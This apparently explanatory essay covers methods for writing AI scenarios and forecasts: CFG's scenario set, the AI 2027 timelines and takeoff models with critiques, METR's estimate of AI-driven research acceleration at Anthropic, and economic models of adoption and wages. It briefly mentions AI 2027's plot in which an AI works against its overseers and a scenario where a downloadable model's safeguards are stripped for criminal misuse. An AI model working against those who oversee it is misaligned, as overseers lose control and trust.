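The three versions of 2033 differ mainly because AI arrives at different times, but futures can differ just as much when the date is the same. *AI 2027* has two endings that share a history until late 2027, when a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down after signs that the AI is working against them. Lifland told AXRP that the second ending was partly a way to ask what success would look like. Writing more than one story led Lifland and his coauthors to a problem they would otherwise have missed. They tried for some time to write a version in which people had long enough to make AI safe, but could not find realistic geopolitical assumptions that allowed it.

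*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, offers another pair. In its scenario "Plateau", developers run short of good training data, investors lose interest, and in 2027 the leading company gambles on one enormous training run. In the ending called "A bright winter", the run disappoints and AI stocks fall sharply, but by 2029 cheap, modest AI tools are part of everyday life. In "Decentralised mayhem", the gamble works. Another company then publishes a similar model for anyone to download, a research collective removes its safeguards, and criminals use it to overwhelm small businesses and local governments. Neither ending reaches transformative AI by 2029, so a forecast date alone would not distinguish them. The timing of both has already proved wrong, though, because they have progress levelling off by late 2026, and AI solved hundreds of open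 problems in mathematics that year.

Scenario planners try to choose such differences deliberately. The best-known tradition comes from the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack's team wrote scenarios for managers in the early 1970s. Before the crisis of 1973, the team had already written some in which the price of oil rose sharply. Wack separated what past events had already determined from what was still uncertain. He explained that if heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach the plains within days, so every scenario should include the flood. The scenarios should differ in what is still uncertain.

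In the "Plateau" scenario, investment dries up, yet by mid-2026 the largest models still use more than 100 times as much computation as GPT-4, because companies funded the data centres before the downturn.

A common next step is to choose two uncertain drivers and treat them as axes, which gives four combinations. CFG presents its scenarios along two axes. One is whether AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities grow rapidly, or whether progress is gradual. The other is whether a single actor dominates development or several compete. The OECD's scenarios for 2030 mainly vary the pace of AI progress, from a stall to an acceleration. A set with one main driver is easier to remember, but readers learn less from it about who controls the technology.

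CFG worked with many more drivers. According to its account of the method, the team began with 25 that could change major decisions about policy, investment or research, then cut them to nine by removing those that mostly cause, or mostly follow from, the others. It dropped a global economic crisis because that would matter mainly by making AI development harder to fund, and job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The remaining nine include whether AI makes AI research at least three times faster, whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree to binding limits.

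The team treated each of the nine as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2^9, or 512, combinations. That is too many scenarios to read, so the team looked at pairs and triplets of answers and discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an arms race between the US and China in a world where AI does not greatly accelerate AI research, which removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. The team grouped the rest into about ten stories and sent drafts to 20 experts. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but reviewers described a long, tense rivalry instead, so the team wrote both endings. The final set has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings.

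CFG chose this method, called morphological analysis, because it can handle more than two axes. Norwegian security planners have also used it, as has the British government in its AI scenarios for 2030. The method makes the judgments visible so that readers can check them, and some should be checked. For example, CFG discarded every combination in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, the American lead over China is less than a year, and there is no international agreement. These conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American, but they can all be true if it is Chinese, because the leading American company would then be behind. Taken literally, the rule excludes a future in which China is far ahead, which is close to one of the possibilities Ord raises for 2035.

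The method is also slow. The project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, and one of the original 25 drivers, the US presidential election of November 2024, was settled before it finished. CFG deliberately left out most day-to-day disruption and changes in particular sectors. Its scenarios cover who leads, who fights and who regulates, so the payroll clerk would learn little from them about work.

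### Whether to attach probabilities

CFG considered assigning a likelihood to each scenario but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to take every scenario seriously and study the decisions that lead to it instead of asking which was most probable. Shell's planners have generally done the same. If managers hear that one scenario has a 40% chance and the others have 20% each, they may plan for the first and ignore the rest, which scenarios are meant to prevent.

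Detailed stories are also hard to assign probabilities to. Lifland told AXRP that he recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI has in *AI 2027*. Those goals are only one detail among hundreds, so the probability of the whole story is close to zero, as it would be for any story that long. Printing that probability would not help readers judge whether the scenario was worth their time.

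But readers will probably supply probabilities of their own if the writer doesn't. Someone who sees ten endings may assume that each has about a 10% chance, but CFG did not choose its endings to be equally likely. It left out futures in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it found misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the set small, not because it thought such futures unlikely. A reader who counted endings would therefore overestimate the chance of trouble. Lifland and his co-authors were partly worried that a single ending would make them look too confident, but a reader could also easily assume that two endings are equally likely.

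People can also more easily choose the future they would like when a set of futures has no probabilities. Ord expects many government ministers to respond to uncertainty about AI in this way. In the Forethought essay, he compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because experts also find it credible that it won't. The comparison depends on the 20%, because the mayor would be right to carry on if the chance were one in a million.

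CFG hopes that policymakers will test their policies against all its scenarios and find some that work in every one. Choosing such a policy doesn't require knowing the odds. Improving the security of hospital computers, for example, would help in "Decentralised mayhem" and do little harm elsewhere. The disagreement matters when a policy helps in one future and wastes money in the others. If a programme is useful only when AI arrives before 2030, and the chance of that is 24%, its benefit in that case has to be more than about four times its cost. If the chance is 3%, the benefit has to be more than 33 times the cost. A government can't responsibly decide whether to fund such a programme using scenarios alone.

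It also matters whose choices the scenario describes. A probability that the United States will sign a treaty is useful to a company or a small country, but much less useful to the American president, who needs to know what would probably happen after signing and after not signing. For readers with that much power, conditional forecasts make more sense than a probability for each scenario.

For dates, at least, a writer can assign probabilities to ranges rather than to stories. The invented forecast gives a 24% chance of arrival before 2030, 56% from 2030 to 2040, and 20% later. Each of the three versions of 2033 can represent one of these ranges. A reader then knows that the early range has about a one in four chance, and that the closed payroll office only illustrates what could happen if transformative AI arrives that early.

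## Ordering events by capability milestones

Each version of the payroll clerk's 2033 needed only one date, the arrival of transformative AI. A longer scenario needs a sequence of events with believable gaps between them. Forecasters usually build this sequence from capability milestones, which are defined levels of AI ability, such as being able to do all of an AI company's programming. They put the milestones in order, estimate how much research separates each from the next, and work out how long that research will take with AI's help.

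### Backcasting

People in AI sometimes call this backcasting, a word the energy researcher John Robinson introduced in 1982 for a different method. Energy planners at the time mostly projected demand from past trends and asked how to meet it. Robinson proposed starting with a future people wanted, such as an energy system that used much less fuel, and working backwards to see whether it was physically possible and which policies would lead to it.

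In a 1990 paper, Robinson divided the work into six steps. The analyst decides what the study is for, sets goals and limits for the end year, describes the present system, and lists the outside influences, such as population growth, that the study will take as given. The analyst then builds scenarios that connect the present to the end state. Finally, the analyst examines the scenarios' social, economic and environmental effects, and revises the scenarios if those effects conflict with the goals.

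Robinson did not claim that the chosen future was likely. AI forecasters mostly start from a milestone they expect, and often fear, and ask what would have to happen first. If nobody can find a believable path, Robinson's analyst would conclude that the goal needs stronger policies or isn't feasible, while an AI forecaster should conclude that the date is too early. *AI 2040*, a later scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*, is closer to Robinson's method because it works toward an outcome the group wanted.

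Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* itself in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing one period at a time until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. They were not aiming for any particular ending the first time. They also built separate models of when AI would reach each milestone, which are easier to check than the story.

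### From research to calendar time

The first step is to define milestones that people could recognise when they happen. "Human-level AI" is a poor milestone because people would disagree about whether it had arrived. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners watch for AI that can complete several-week software projects on its own, or AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The second would be hard for outsiders to observe because only the AI companies have the data, and someone has to decide what "substantially" means.

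Next, the forecaster puts the milestones in order. This works best if each milestone requires all the capabilities of the one before it, plus something harder, because AI then can't reach them out of order. The forecaster estimates how many months the research between milestones would take at a fixed pace, such as that of human researchers working without AI, and divides by the expected speed-up from AI. A gap of 36 months at the unaided pace would take about 21 months at 1.7 times that pace and 12 months at three times.

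The same arithmetic works backwards. Suppose the end of 2032, the median in the invented forecast, refers to AI in a laboratory that can do nearly all office work. Suppose also that 36 months of unaided research separate it from AI that can do all of a company's programming.

| Speed-up from AI | Time for the last 36 months of research | Latest date for the programming milestone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 months | end of 2029 |
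| 1.7 times | 21 months | March 2031 |
| 3 times | 12 months | end of 2031 |

With a larger speed-up, the earlier milestone can come later. If AI still couldn't do all the programming at the end of 2031, even a threefold speed-up would not be enough to meet the 2032 date.

The speed-up will probably grow along the way, so the slow early part will take up most of the time. If the first 12 months of research go at the unaided pace, the next 12 at 1.7 times that pace and the last 12 at three times, the total is 12 + 7 + 4, or 23 months. Dividing 36 months by the average speed-up of 1.9 would give 19 months, which is too short.

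The last step is to check whether the company would have enough chips and electricity. Suppose, as an invented example, that a milestone requires 30,000 copies of an AI programmer, all running on 5% of a company's chips. A company with two million chips could give each copy just over three chips. If each copy needs ten, the company needs six million. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that raises its power use from 3 gigawatts to 9. The extra 6 gigawatts is about what six large nuclear reactors produce, so a scenario that gave the company six months to find that much power would be hard to believe.

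### The timelines model behind *AI 2027*

The first big milestone in *AI 2027* is the superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as an AI that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and that the company could run at 30 copies per human research engineer using 5% of its computing power. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them.

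Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder in two ways. The first extends a trend in time horizons, a measure from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the AI completes at a given success rate. In early 2025 the best model had a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, and they estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 10 years on METR's tasks, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough.

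The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when AI would match the best humans on it, then listed what such an AI still couldn't do. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates.

| Gap after RE-Bench (median months at the 2024 pace) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
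| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a guide, because they underestimate the median of the total. Each gap could turn out much longer than its median but not much shorter. The simulation drew a value for every gap thousands of times. It made the draws correlated because an AI that struggles with one gap will probably struggle with others.

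The simulation then shortened the total to account for AI speeding up algorithmic progress. Lifland and Jurkovic thought this progress would be 5–60% faster than in 2024 once AI matched the best humans on RE-Bench. By the time of the superhuman coder, Lifland estimated it would be 8.5 times as fast as in 2024, and Jurkovic estimated 5.5 times. They attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, so Lifland's figure implies that overall progress would be 4.75 times as fast, the average of 8.5 and 1. If the pace rises smoothly to that level, his 42.5 months shrink to roughly 20.

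*AI 2027* also assumes that the growth rate of computing power would halve from 2029, because companies could not keep increasing their spending so quickly. *Comments on AI 2027* calls it implausible that computing power and algorithms would both keep improving exponentially after 2028, even at half the rate. *METR Time Horizons* argues that continuing the build-up of chips after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, so if companies don't reach AGI during the build-up, progress across the field would slow and AGI might come much later.

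In April 2025 the second method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three moved their medians later, to 2030, 2028 and 2033, after considering factors outside the model, such as politics and the economy. The FutureSearch forecasters explain in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that forecasting inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. They also thought organising a team of AI agents would be difficult, because someone has to decide which approach to try first, which agent does what, and how to combine the results.

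A list of gaps leaves out any that nobody has thought of. *Comments on AI 2027* argues that this kind of forecast has a poor record because people keep discovering new gaps after AI has crossed the old ones. A reply printed there says it was clearer with earlier benchmarks that AI would still have a long way to go after solving them, but concedes that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. The forecast's row for anything the forecasters missed is supposed to cover this problem. Lifland gave it 5.5 months and FutureSearch nearly 15, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that disagreement in advance.

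### titotal's critique

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous critic, published a long attack on the timelines model after reading its text and code. Much of it concerned the time-horizon method, particularly a curve on which horizons grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave this kind of growth a 45% chance.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, then all future doublings together take 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by December 2028, whatever AI can do today. Going from 15 minutes to 10 working years takes about 16.3 doublings, or 37 months on this curve, which gives April 2028. If AI had started a million times worse, with a horizon of about a thousandth of a second, it would reach 10 working years only seven months later on this curve, compared with seven and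 a half years later on an ordinary exponential.

A model that barely responds to how capable AI is today has a serious problem. Lifland replied that the 45% was never meant to apply to every starting point, because someone who assumes a much shorter horizon should also think it less likely that growth has already become faster than exponential. In May 2025, Lifland changed the model so that the chance of accelerating growth rises as horizons lengthen. The change is reasonable, but the date still depends heavily on a judgment about when the acceleration begins, and METR had few data points to inform that judgment.

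titotal also criticised the RE-Bench forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, but the top of an S-curve determines much of its shape, and nobody knew the highest possible score. They had assumed it was around 2. The authors replied that they were indeed guessing, and that a guess seemed better than not fitting a curve at all. They agreed that their RE-Bench dates did not match their time-horizon trend, and that it might be better to drop RE-Bench from the model. They also apologised for a graph they had posted on social media, which did not closely represent the path their model typically took to a superhuman coder in March 2027.

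Lifland had already revised the forecasts in May, before titotal's critique appeared, following suggestions from Peter Johnson. The revision moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the other method's from December 2028 to March 2030. The biggest single cause was a better treatment of diminishing returns, which added 13 months to one median and 8 to the other.

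The AI Futures Project later replaced the whole model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

### From coder to superintelligence

The timelines model ends at the superhuman coder. For the rest of 2027, the scenario relies on a second supplement, the takeoff forecast, which adds three milestones. A superhuman AI researcher does for all of AI research what the superhuman coder does for programming. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at AI research than the best human. Artificial superintelligence is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

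For each gap, the supplement gives the time humans would need without AI help or more computing power. It also gives each milestone a multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress would be with AI's help. The multipliers are 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for the superhuman researcher, 250 for the superintelligent researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence. If the multiplier rises smoothly from m₁ to m₂ over a gap, the gap takes the human-only time × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂)/ln(m₂/m₁).

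| Stretch | Humans alone (median) | Multiplier | Time with AI, by this formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 3.4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.1 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

The scenario compresses more than a century of human research into less than ten months, going from March 2027 to superintelligence by the end of the year. If the last stretch needed 190 years of human-only research instead of 95, superintelligence would arrive only two months later, but if all the multipliers were ten times smaller, the whole sequence would take eight years.

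The usual objection to such large multipliers comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI cannot speed up 1% of the work, the total can never go more than 100 times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. A multiplier of 250 is possible only if such work makes up at most 0.4% of the total, and one of 2,000 only if it makes up at most 0.05%. These conditions are demanding because training runs and experiments take time on chips. Defenders of the supplement can answer that a superintelligent researcher would run fewer and better experiments and avoid many of the slow steps, rather than do the same work faster. Nobody has yet observed a multiplier anywhere near 25, so neither side can test its view of the later milestones.

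### METR's look inside Anthropic

Some evidence about the early part of the sequence was available by late 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training runs, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

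The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

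Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's unreleased internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But new methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes an earlier acceleration that coincided with reasoning models, which improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on three measures. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the faster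 progress in late 2025, so the 80% is a judgment about what would have happened without AI's help.

Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. Progress was only twice as fast at the time. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and not everyone uses the best model. Research also needs chips and finished experiments as well as labour. Suppose that AI makes all the labour 12 times as fast, that progress is 1.7 times as fast as a result, and that everything else keeps its old pace. The part that AI can't speed up must then have taken about 55% of the time originally. Even infinitely fast labour could not raise the pace above 1.8 times the original, so little further acceleration would be possible.

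Much therefore depends on whether researchers can work around such bottlenecks. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer their productivity from a rise in Anthropic's code output, though some colleagues disagree with his conclusion. A commenter on Kwa's estimate points out that if half of the work was originally not coding, and coding could not replace any of it, code output could never more than double. A larger rise would suggest that researchers can use extra code in place of other work, for example by trying many ideas instead of thinking longer about a few. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of them.

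Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR discloses this at the top of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complain that too much is missing and that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. METR has still questioned the company's account. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

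### The November 2026 forecasts

Five days after METR published its estimate, Lifland and colleagues used it to revise their forecasts. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. Roughly, if the total pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone raises the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, times the old one. With the same 80%, a total of 1.3 gives 1.24 and a total of 3 gives 2.6. At those speeds, the 36 months of research in the example above would take from 14 to 29 months.

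The group had not expected this. Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the group's most aggressive, put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. Anthropic seems to have reached that speed-up five months before it happens in *AI 2027*, although in August the group had judged that events were running slower than in the scenario.

Most of the new forecasts are for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher. Under the group's current definition, this milestone is reached when a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated to this milestone in several ways.

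| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its judgment about which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertain parameters |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend how much each extra ECI point adds to AI's help with research | December 2027, or July 2027 if AI gave no real help a year earlier |
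| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if improvements in software alone can sustain the acceleration | some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first four methods do not account for progress accelerating further as AI automates more of the research, which would bring their dates forward. The self-reports could be too optimistic, which would make the fourth method's dates too early. The methods also share much of their evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several of them would be wrong in the same direction.

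The last method uses the full model from Lifland and colleagues, which simulates many histories, each with its own assumptions about how quickly AI improves and how much it helps. They kept only the histories in which AI was speeding up progress by the amount METR had estimated for November 2026, and looked at when the superhuman researcher arrived. In the typical remaining history, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the arrival dates moved later, because histories that met both conditions tended to show slower growth.

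Filtering is a sensible way to use the evidence, but it can make the evidence seem more exact than it is. Suppose the original set has 200 histories with a current speed-up of about 1.3 and 20 with about 1.7. If METR's findings are three times as likely in a world with the higher speed-up, the weights become 200 and 60, so the slower histories are still more than three times as likely. Keeping only the 1.7 histories would discard the more likely group. On the other hand, when something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their assumptions but reached no firm conclusion, and they warn that they wrote the update quickly and may have made errors.

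Their resulting forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 was a large change for Lifland, whose median had been around 2030. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and complains that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility.

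### Evidence from other companies

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, although its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more computing power and more investment in the organisation.

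Google's executives sounded more excited. In the same month, according to *2027* by the blogger therandomarchivist, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin spoke of getting onto a "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases. Then on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

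These statements may be consistent. AI could help a company release models more often without changing how fast its capability index rises, or the help could have become important only in the last few weeks. But "a major factor" is not a measurement, and executives have reasons to impress investors. The October report is better evidence about Google up to that point, and a good reason not to apply Anthropic's 1.7 to the whole industry.

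Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, questions the measurements themselves. Benchmark tasks need clear right answers, while real work is messier. According to Naam, data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts suggest. The length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which had not released anything as detailed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

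Naam's objection would not make AI research slow. METR's estimate concerns how fast scores on well-specified tasks are rising, and that pace can double while AI improves gradually at messy work. But the objection matters a great deal for the next milestone, because a company could not do without its human researchers until AI could also handle the messy work. A forecaster who takes Naam seriously would keep the milestones in the same order and lengthen the gap before the superhuman researcher.

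### Events outside the laboratory

Every date in these sequences refers to something that happens inside an AI company. The models that sped up progress at Anthropic were unreleased when METR studied them, so most people had never used them. A company with a superhuman AI researcher might keep it for its own research for months, during which the payroll clerk's job could stay the same. Even if AI could do all white-collar work, that would not determine how many hospitals buy it, what it costs them, or who is responsible when it pays someone the wrong amount.

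Events in the wider world need not follow the same order either. An employer might stop hiring because it expects better AI next year, so jobs could disappear before AI reaches the milestone at which it was expected to do them. Governments and companies could also change the order by slowing AI development. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI and opposition from Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump. The forecasts for 2027 assume no substantial slowdown, so they cannot help a writer decide which side will prevail.

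## Working out the economy of a given year

To describe the economy of a given year, a writer has to work out how much people use AI, given what it can do, and then how that use affects output, jobs, wages, prices and ownership. For example, a hospital that could replace its payroll clerk with AI still has to decide to do it, and the clerk then has to find other work.

The natural starting point is the economy of late 2026. In the third quarter the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to the revised official estimate that Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The upward revision reflected consumer spending and business investment, which the AI build-out was fuelling. But the 4.3% figure does not measure AI's effect on productivity, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside ever makes anyone more productive.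 Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. A quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

### From capability to output

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, sets out a method for deriving the state of the economy from AI capabilities. It describes three scenarios for the start of 2030 but assigns them no probabilities.

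The method first approximates the rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined, by multiplying four numbers: the share of all paid work that AI can affect, the share of that work for which people use AI, the cost saving when they do (as a natural logarithm), and labor's 60% share of national income. In the "substantial" scenario this gives 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.032, or about 3%. GDP rises by 8.3%, much more than TFP, because cheap AI makes it worthwhile to build more machines and data centres.

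| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
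| Wages in office and professional jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Capability and use count equally in this calculation. If AI could affect 60% of work and people used it for a fifth of that work, productivity would rise as much as if AI could affect 20% of work and people used it for three-fifths of that. But in the first economy most people would have a little help with their jobs, while in the second a smaller group would find their jobs almost unrecognisable.

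Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. When they put the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario. Opinions varied widely, and about 30% of the adults expected AI to save no time, even on tasks suited to it.

### How quickly people use it

Adoption takes time. A hospital, for example, has to connect new software to old records and wait for existing contracts to end. A firm that has adopted AI may use it for only a few tasks, and only some of the time. Korinek and colleagues note that 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, but assume that in mid-2026 people used it for only 10% of the work it could affect.

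From that 10%, they assume an S-shaped curve in which use spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100%. Their scenarios stop in 2030. Extending the same curves, which they do not do, gives these dates:

| Use at the start of 2030 | Use at the start of 2033 | Reaches half | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | end of 2035 | mid-2045 |
| 40% | 76% | late 2030 | early 2035 |
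| 60% | 93% | mid-2029 | spring 2032 |

All three curves start from the same point but reach 90% up to 13 years apart. On the slowest curve, most payroll offices might stay open well into the 2030s, even with an AI system that could do the payroll clerk's whole job.

A new capability need not start again at the bottom of the curve. If the hospital already uses AI for half its payroll, it could switch to a better model in an afternoon. *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a superforecaster's post on the blog Bayesian Investor, makes a stronger objection to long lags. Sufficiently capable AI could run new companies that replace the slow ones, so the economy would not have to wait for existing firms to reorganise. A new hospital would still need a building and nurses, but a payroll contractor with almost no staff could take over the clerk's work within months.

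### Work that AI does not speed up

Even if everyone used AI at once, Amdahl's law would limit the gain in output, just as it limits the speed of research. Suppose a typical bundle of goods and services takes 100 hours to produce, and AI makes half of that work ten times faster. The bundle now takes 50 + 5 = 55 hours, so the same workforce can produce 100/55 ≈ 1.8 times as much. If AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster, the bundle takes 10 + 9 = 19 hours and output rises 5.3-fold. Spread over ten years, these gains add about 6% and 18% a year to the growth that would have happened anyway.

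In the 1.8-fold case, workers end up spending 91% of their time on the half of the work that AI did not speed up. Even infinitely fast AI could only double output if it did half of the work, or raise it tenfold if it did 90%.

The example depends on several assumptions. Every bundle needs the same proportions of fast and slow work. People work the same total hours, and those whose tasks disappear move at once to the slow tasks and do them equally well. Buildings, machines and energy keep up with output, and the AI costs nothing. Adoption is complete after ten years, when the extra growth stops.

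Assuming fixed proportions understates the gains, because in practice people buy more of whatever becomes cheaper. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when proportions are fixed. If a share s of the work becomes ten times faster, output rises by a factor of [(1 − s) + s × 10^−(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ)), or 10^s when σ is 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Half of work ten times faster | 90% of work ten times faster |
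|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.8-fold, 6% a year | 5.3-fold, 18% a year |
| 0.5 | 2.3-fold, 9% a year | 6.8-fold, 21% a year |
| 1 | 3.2-fold, 12% a year | 7.9-fold, 23% a year |

Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but acknowledge that estimates range from below one to above one. In the 90% case, this choice matters much less than whether AI can do 90% of the work. Current evidence doesn't settle that, particularly for physical jobs.

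### Jobs, wages, prices and ownership

The least realistic assumption in the arithmetic above is that workers move instantly from one task to another. Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. AI can directly affect the work of the first group, which makes up 62% of employment and consists of managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, including the payroll clerk. The second group is everyone else, including electricians, cleaners and care aides. A clerk who loses a job has to look for another, often in an occupation where clerical experience doesn't count for much.

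In the extreme scenario, employment in the clerk's group falls 21.5% between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, and 17.9% of the group is unemployed. Those who keep their jobs earn slightly less than in 2026. Employers elsewhere compete for scarce workers, so a care aide earns a third more than without AI. The average wage is up 9.7%, but a writer who gave only that figure would miss both the losses in the clerk's group and the care aide's gain.

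The model assumes perfect competition, so prices follow costs. In the extreme scenario, the cost of work done with AI falls by about 55% before wages and the cost of capital adjust. Payroll services and contract reviews should become much cheaper, while a visit from a plumber should become more expensive because plumbers' wages have risen. If one company owned the only AI that could do payroll, it could charge just below a payroll clerk's old salary and keep most of the saving.

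Even with competition, owners of capital receive nearly all the extra income in the extreme scenario. Total labor income is 0.5% higher than without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. So to work out whether the clerk's family is better off, a writer needs to know what the family owns and what the government taxes and pays out.

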